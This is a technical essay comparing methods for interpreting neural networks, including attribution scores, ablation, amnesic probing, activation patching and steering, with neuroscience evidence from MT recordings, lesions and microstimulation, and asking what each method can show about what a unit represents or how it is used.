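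The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

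SHAP can fairly be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. In the example with models A and B, 2 correctly measures how far the feature has moved the output from its baseline. But this doesn't justify using SHAP to decide what to change, as many people do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the result. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow.

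*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a list of scores can't capture a highly non-linear model, and proves that such scores also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In our example, units 1 and 2 would get a single score as a pair, so the credit wouldn't have to be divided between them, but the score wouldn't show which of the two carries the motion.

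Wilming and colleagues tested methods against a different standard, under which a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They derived the scores for a suppressor mathematically. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all assigned it importance. Activation patterns did not, and neither did two other methods based on how the model's average output varies with the feature across the data. The successful methods all used the correlations in the data, but so did the second version of SHAP, so using them is not enough.

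A common way to check an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highly and see whether the model gets worse. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this check has the same flaw. If we set x₂ to zero in our example, the decoder's output becomes y + d, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing the average of y. The check would therefore confirm that unit 2 matters to the decoder's performance, even though the unit does not represent y.

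Their standard works well for suppressors in linear problems, but it needs changing for features that matter only in combination, because it is applied to one feature at a time. In the mouse maze, it would count both cues as unimportant, since only their combination indicated the rewarded direction.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to such cases. In its example, the label depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The model's inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise, and the best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so x₃ gets a nonzero attribution on almost every trial although it contains only noise.

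Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does. It then applies the covariance correction using training examples, with more weight on those near the input. In the example, this brings the score for x₃ almost to zero. PatternLocal also did consistently better than other methods on test images in which the researchers had hidden simple shapes in noise, so they knew which pixels mattered.

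The method needs representative training data and a neighbourhood that is neither too small nor too large. The calculation that gives x₃ a score of exactly zero uses the covariances of the full dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the examples spread about equally in all directions and the correlations vanish, so the correction would return roughly the original gradient. A neighbourhood that is too large loses the local detail the method is meant to capture.

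### Choosing a score and testing it

Many of these disputes come from using a score that answers one question as if it answered another. The first step is therefore to decide whether the question is about prediction, content or cause, and then to choose the score to match:

- For prediction, measure how much a unit improves accuracy on new trials when added to the others, or use Shapley shares of explained variance. A suppressor should get credit.

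- For content, use each unit's covariance with the variable, or the activation pattern of an accurate decoder. If the variable may depend on a combination of units, test small groups as well. A suppressor should get no credit.

- For cause in an artificial network, use gradients for very small changes. For larger ones, make the change and run the network again. A suppressor should get credit if the network uses it. In a brain, the question requires an intervention such as silencing the unit.

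Running the network again is often practical. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, with a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so attributions remain useful for choosing which features to test.

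The second step is to test the score on data where the answer is known. Human judgement is a poor substitute, because people may accept a wrong explanation that looks familiar or reject a correct one that surprises them. Haufe and colleagues describe a test in which researchers added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so they knew which parts of each image should score highly.

Neuroscientists can do something similar with their own recordings by assigning random labels to the trials, so that no unit carries the label, and then adding a small response to the label in a few chosen units. The noise and its correlations are still real, but the researchers now know which units carry the label. If many of the other units also get high scores, units that don't carry the real labels will probably get high scores too. Good results are weaker evidence that the scores are right for the real labels,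 because the real signal may be spread across the units differently from the artificial one.

To learn which units affect a network's output, researchers can change each unit in a random sample and measure the effect. They can check whether the attributions rank these units correctly before relying on attributions for the remaining units. The sample should include units with low scores, because testing only the highest-ranked units would not reveal influential ones that the method had missed.

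## Testing by intervention whether the information is used

A researcher can change a unit in an artificial network and rerun it within seconds. Neuroscientists often have to start with neurons they can only record from, and work up to experiments in which they induce activity in the brain and predict what the animal will report. Researchers in both fields have learned that an intervention can have a real effect and still lead to the wrong conclusion.

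### Neurons that predict a choice

When the motion in a field of dots is faint, a monkey that sees the same stimulus many times will sometimes report rightward motion and sometimes leftward. The spike counts of its MT neurons vary too. If the monkey relies on those neurons, its reports should vary with their spike counts.

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, looked for this link in 299 MT neurons from four monkeys. For each stimulus, they separated the trials on which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction from those on which it chose the opposite direction. A neuron's *choice probability* is the probability that a random trial from the first group has a higher spike count than a random trial from the second. It is 0.5 if the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice.

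The average was about 0.55, and neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. The link was weak, but several tests counted against other explanations for it. Repeating identical dot patterns made no detectable difference, which suggests that the link did not come from small variations in the motion affecting both the neuron and the monkey. Such variations normally occur even at a fixed motion strength, because the exact positions of the dots differ between trials. The positive link disappeared when the researchers moved the dots out of the part of the visual field the neuron responds to. The difference in firing also appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant, whereas feedback from a developing decision should have made it grow.

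Shared noise is a more serious problem, because it can let a neuron predict the choice without contributing to it. Suppose a monkey decides by averaging 100 equally noisy neurons, and each pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed and both choices are equally common, each neuron has a choice probability of about 0.65. Another neuron that the monkey ignores completely, but whose noise has the same correlation with each of the 100, has a choice probability of about 0.64.

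Feedback can also matter in other brain areas. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) separated the effects of the stimulus and the choice while monkeys judged their own movement. Neurons in two areas had similar tuning curves during the task, but the tuning came mainly from the senses in one area and mainly from choice-related signals in the other.

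### Sensory information that reaches the choice

A response can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice even if none of the stimulus information affects the choice. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an animal should turn left for green and right for blue. Two neurons each fire their first spike sooner after green than after blue, so the sum of the two delays indicates the colour. However, a later brain area that receives no signal of when the stimulus appeared can't measure either delay. It can detect only which neuron fired first, which depends on the difference between the delays. If the animal turns according to that difference, the spike times predict its choices even though those choices don't depend on the colour.

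Panzeri and colleagues therefore look for *intersection information*, the part of the information about the stimulus that the animal uses to choose. Their simplest measure is the share of trials on which a decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly. Suppose the decoder is right on 80% of trials and the animal on 75%. Both will be right on 60% of trials if their errors are unrelated, and on 75% if the animal is right only when the decoder is.

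Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, developed a version of intersection information based on information theory. The software toolbox *MINT* (2025) uses this version to analyze populations of neurons, such as those in the auditory cortex of mice distinguishing tones.

These measures rule out the two-spike case, but a neuron that receives a copy of the relevant signal can still score well. If researchers also record the neurons that supply the copy, they may be able to separate the first neuron's contribution from theirs statistically. Researchers can rarely record every neuron that might matter, so Panzeri and colleagues conclude that only an intervention can show whether the information is used.

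### Lesions and stimulation in MT

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990), Newsome, Britten and colleagues report injecting a toxin into MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey needed a motion signal three to eight times as strong to judge direction in the opposite half of its visual field. The injection did not affect its direction judgements in the other half or its ability to judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes. After a small lesion, performance recovered within a week. Destroying all of MT on one side left a permanent but milder impairment, so other pathways can apparently compensate for some of the loss.

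A lesion does not reveal what the destroyed neurons contributed. As Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might have supplied only a constant background drive to some other area that held the signals about direction. The stimulation experiment led by Salzman was more specific, because it tested a prediction about which direction the monkey would report more often.

The experiment was possible because neighbouring MT neurons tend to prefer the same direction of motion. The researchers placed an electrode among neurons with a shared preference and positioned the dots where those neurons would respond. Some dots moved together while the rest appeared at random. On half the trials, a weak current (10 microamperes, 200 pulses per second) ran as long as the dots were visible. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and earned a reward only if it chose the dots' actual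 direction.

Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the monkey's reports towards the neurons' preferred direction. If shifts in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of at least 29 going towards the preferred direction would be about 3 in 100 million. The current had the same effect as making an additional 7.7% of the dots move together at one site, and an additional 20.1% at another.

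Two further results suggest that the current acted on signals about motion at a particular place. In one experiment, the neurons' preferred direction reversed as the electrode advanced, and stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart biased the monkey's judgements in opposite directions. The effect largely disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

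Results are harder to interpret when stimulation doesn't have the expected effect. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews experiments in which researchers stimulated face-selective regions in patients. In one study, stimulation at two thirds of the sites caused face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating a face region produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. Later visual areas may normally use patterns of activity that a current at one point can't reproduce, so failing to affect face perception this way is weak evidence that the neurons play no part in it.

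Stimulating neurons can change an animal's choices even if those neurons don't supply the relevant information. For example, the stimulation might raise the animal's attention without telling it anything about the stimulus. To rule this out, researchers can impose several patterns of activity and check whether the animal chooses each time as if it had perceived the stimulus that the pattern normally indicates. The MT experiment comes close to this test because the stimulated sites had different preferred directions, and the animals' choices shifted toward the preferred direction of each site.

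### Silencing units in artificial networks

The network equivalent of a lesion is *ablation*, which means fixing a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, for every input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether selective units matter most to image classifiers. They measured each unit's selectivity for a class of images as

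selectivity = (μmax − μother) / (μmax + μother)

Here μmax is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μother is its average for all the other classes. The score is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks may not need individually selective units to perform well.

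Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show the damage to individual classes. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Ablating that unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

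Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did more harm to the worst-affected class. Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, because some classes will do worse by chance. But chance would not explain why removing a bed unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms, or why removing a waterfall unit halves accuracy on waterfalls. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a weaker relationship between selectivity and the effect on the worst-affected class, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

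Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can test whether a trained network depends on its selective units, but not whether a network could have learned the task without any. They therefore added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity. In one network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, while rewarding selectivity made networks perform worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that reducing selectivity also made networks more robust to corrupted images.

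These results are compatible. A network can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even though another network could recognise them with bed information spread over many units. The loss of accuracy on particular classes is the more relevant evidence for interpreting a unit in an existing network.

Ablation studies can miss the importance of units that duplicate one another. If a later stage takes the maximum of two units with identical activations, silencing either one changes nothing, although silencing both would severely impair the network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks represented some features redundantly in this way. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided the problem by removing units in groups. Ablating the five units most important for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40%,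 while ablating random units had almost no effect.

Large language models can compensate when a component is switched off. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues switched off single attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that later layers often made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. A small drop in performance after a component is switched off may therefore understate what it does in the intact model.

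A large drop in performance can be just as uninformative. In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that removing one particular weight from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model destroyed its ability to write coherent text. The model needs that weight to write, but this does not show that the weight stores the English language. The 2026 work on neurons avoids this problem by testing more specific predictions, such as whether scaling the "say a capital" neuron switches the model's answer between a capital and a state.

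### Removing a direction

If information is spread over many units, researchers can remove a direction from the activations instead. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to identify a property such as part of speech, then removed the component of the activations along the directions the probe used. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces the activations x with

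x′ = x − (w · x)w

They trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

BERT apparently did not use one property that was easy to decode, whether a word began a phrase. A probe identified this with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing the information from the last layer left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0%. (Accuracy was this high because BERT's input included the words it was predicting.) The model might still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much the property mattered for predicting words.

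Removing information about grammatical roles, such as subject and object, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but very little of that drop was specific to grammar. The procedure removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

The procedure removes so much because a probe's weights are a poor guide to where a property is encoded. In the suppressor example, the two units have responses y + d and d, where y is the motion and d is arousal, and the best decoder of y has weights (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves both units with a response of y/2 + d, from which a second probe can still partly recover y. Removing the second probe's direction then eliminates all that remains, including the arousal signal.

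*Mean projection* instead removes, for each class, the direction between its average activation and that of the others. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), so one step removes all of y and leaves d intact. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares mean projection with the original procedure and with LEACE, which provably removes all linearly decodable information about a property. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of removal, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Without any removal, its accuracy was 94.1%.

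| Property removed | Original method / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than removing the property itself for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT used those two. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. The effect of grammatical roles is real, but it is 7 to 15 percentage points instead of 87.

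Both studies also gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its final stage. This should restore performance if the property was the only information removed. After grammatical roles were removed, accuracy returned to about 97% with the newer methods but only 87% with the original one, which suggests that the original method had destroyed other information too.

### Swapping activations between inputs

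*Activation swapping*, often called activation patching, replaces a piece of information with a wrong value, rather than taking it away as ablation and removal do. Suppose a language model scores "is" 4 points above "are" after "The parent", and "are" 4 points above "is" after "The parents". We save a neuron's activation from the plural sentence and insert it while the model processes the singular one. If the model now scores "are" 2 points above "is", the swap has moved the gap by 6 points out of 8, or 75% of the difference between the two sentences.

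A swap is less artificial than setting the neuron to zero, because the inserted activation is one the neuron really produces. A swap also tests a specific prediction, much like stimulating an MT site with a known preference.

Researchers can swap the component along one direction and leave everything else alone, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can be misleading. Imagine three units and a property z that is 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Unit 1's response is z, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 can affect the output but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Unit 3's response is z, and it is what the model actually uses:

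output = 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3)

For a singular sentence, the activations are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. For a plural one, they are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose we replace the singular sentence's value along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally with the plural sentence's value. The singular activations become (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for a plural.

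The swap missed unit 3 entirely, even though it seems to have found where the model stores the property. It worked by using the difference in unit 1, which has no effect, to switch on unit 2, which is normally dormant. Swapping either unit alone would do nothing. Makelov and colleagues reported the same kind of illusion in a task where a language model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, and in factual recall.

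Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop methods for finding such directions, disputed this in a reply. They argued that the formal definition of an illusion also covers some explanations that everyone would consider good, and that the real examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Their first point means that meeting the definition is not enough reason to reject an explanation, but the toy example is still misleading. Researchers can guard against such illusions by checking whether a swap pushes any unit outside its normal range, as it does with unit 2, and whether each part of the direction has the expected effect on its own.

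### Adding a vector

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, for instance to make its answers more negative in tone. Many researchers interpret its success using the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that directions in the activations correspond to concepts. If the hypothesis is right, adding a larger multiple of a direction should strengthen its concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

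Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found clear exceptions to both. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third.

Ordinary units can produce such behaviour. Let x be how much of the vector we add, and let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A later stage could compute

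ReLU(x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

This is 1 when x is 2, but 0 when x is below 1 or above 3. Other units with different thresholds could respond only to a strength of 5, or only to a strength of 8, so each strength could trigger a different behaviour.

Critics could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because he optimised them to have these effects. Hewitt replies that the averages researchers often use to build steering vectors are odd too, and that optimised vectors steer better. He invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. He also accepts that some directions may really behave linearly.

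The objection has some force if the question is how the model represents concepts when nobody is steering it. But it also applies to much of the steering evidence for the hypothesis. If researchers search for a vector that makes a model's output negative, finding one shows that the vector can have this effect, but not that the model normally uses that direction for negativity. In MT, the researchers first measured the neurons' preferences and then predicted the effect of stimulating them. A steering experiment is more convincing if researchers derive the vector from the model's responses to ordinary text and predict its effect in advance.

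### Lesions in a microprocessor

In 2017, Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience methods on a system that people already understood, the microprocessor from an early Atari games console. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked which of three games the chip could still start. Removing some of them stopped only *Donkey Kong*, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have called them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

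The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of adding two numbers, which many programs can use, so none is specific to a game. A transistor might matter to only one of the three games because only that game needed a particular operation at startup. The lesion does stop *Donkey Kong*, but calling theturned-off part a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" reflects the researchers' choice of games.

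The MT lesion had a similar pattern, since it impaired judgements of motion but not of stationary stripes. That result alone would be open to the same doubt. The stimulation results make the label more secure because they match each site's preferred direction.

### Three criteria and one worked case

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a component of a language model represents a property only if it meets three criteria. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test the first criterion with probes and the second by removing the information. To test the third, they can change the activations to indicate the wrong value, then check whether the model behaves as if that value were true.

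One example is the claim that BERT's last layer represents whether a word is a noun, a verb or another broad part of speech. Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT with the word hidden, so that it had to predict the word from the rest of the sentence. A probe identified the hidden word's part of speech from the last layer with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common one, so the layer meets the criterion for information.

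Removing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 54.6%. This is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict words. The 24-point drop may overstate how important part of speech is, since the original removal method also damages other information. But when BERT could see the words, removing part of speech by any of the three methods did more harm than removing random directions.

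These experiments do not test misrepresentation, because removing information leaves no wrong value for the model to use. To test it, researchers could give BERT the sentence "She bought a new ___", where the missing word should be a noun, and change the activations to indicate a verb. If BERT then favours verbs that fit the sentence's topic, it is using the altered activations as information about part of speech. If it predicts random words, the change may just have damaged the activations.

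The MT experiment provides the kind of evidence missing here. In the two sessions that Newsome and colleagues describe in detail, stimulating neurons increased reports of their preferred direction even when the dots were moving the opposite way. The stimulated neurons' activity then indicated the wrong direction, and the monkey sometimes acted on it and lost its reward.
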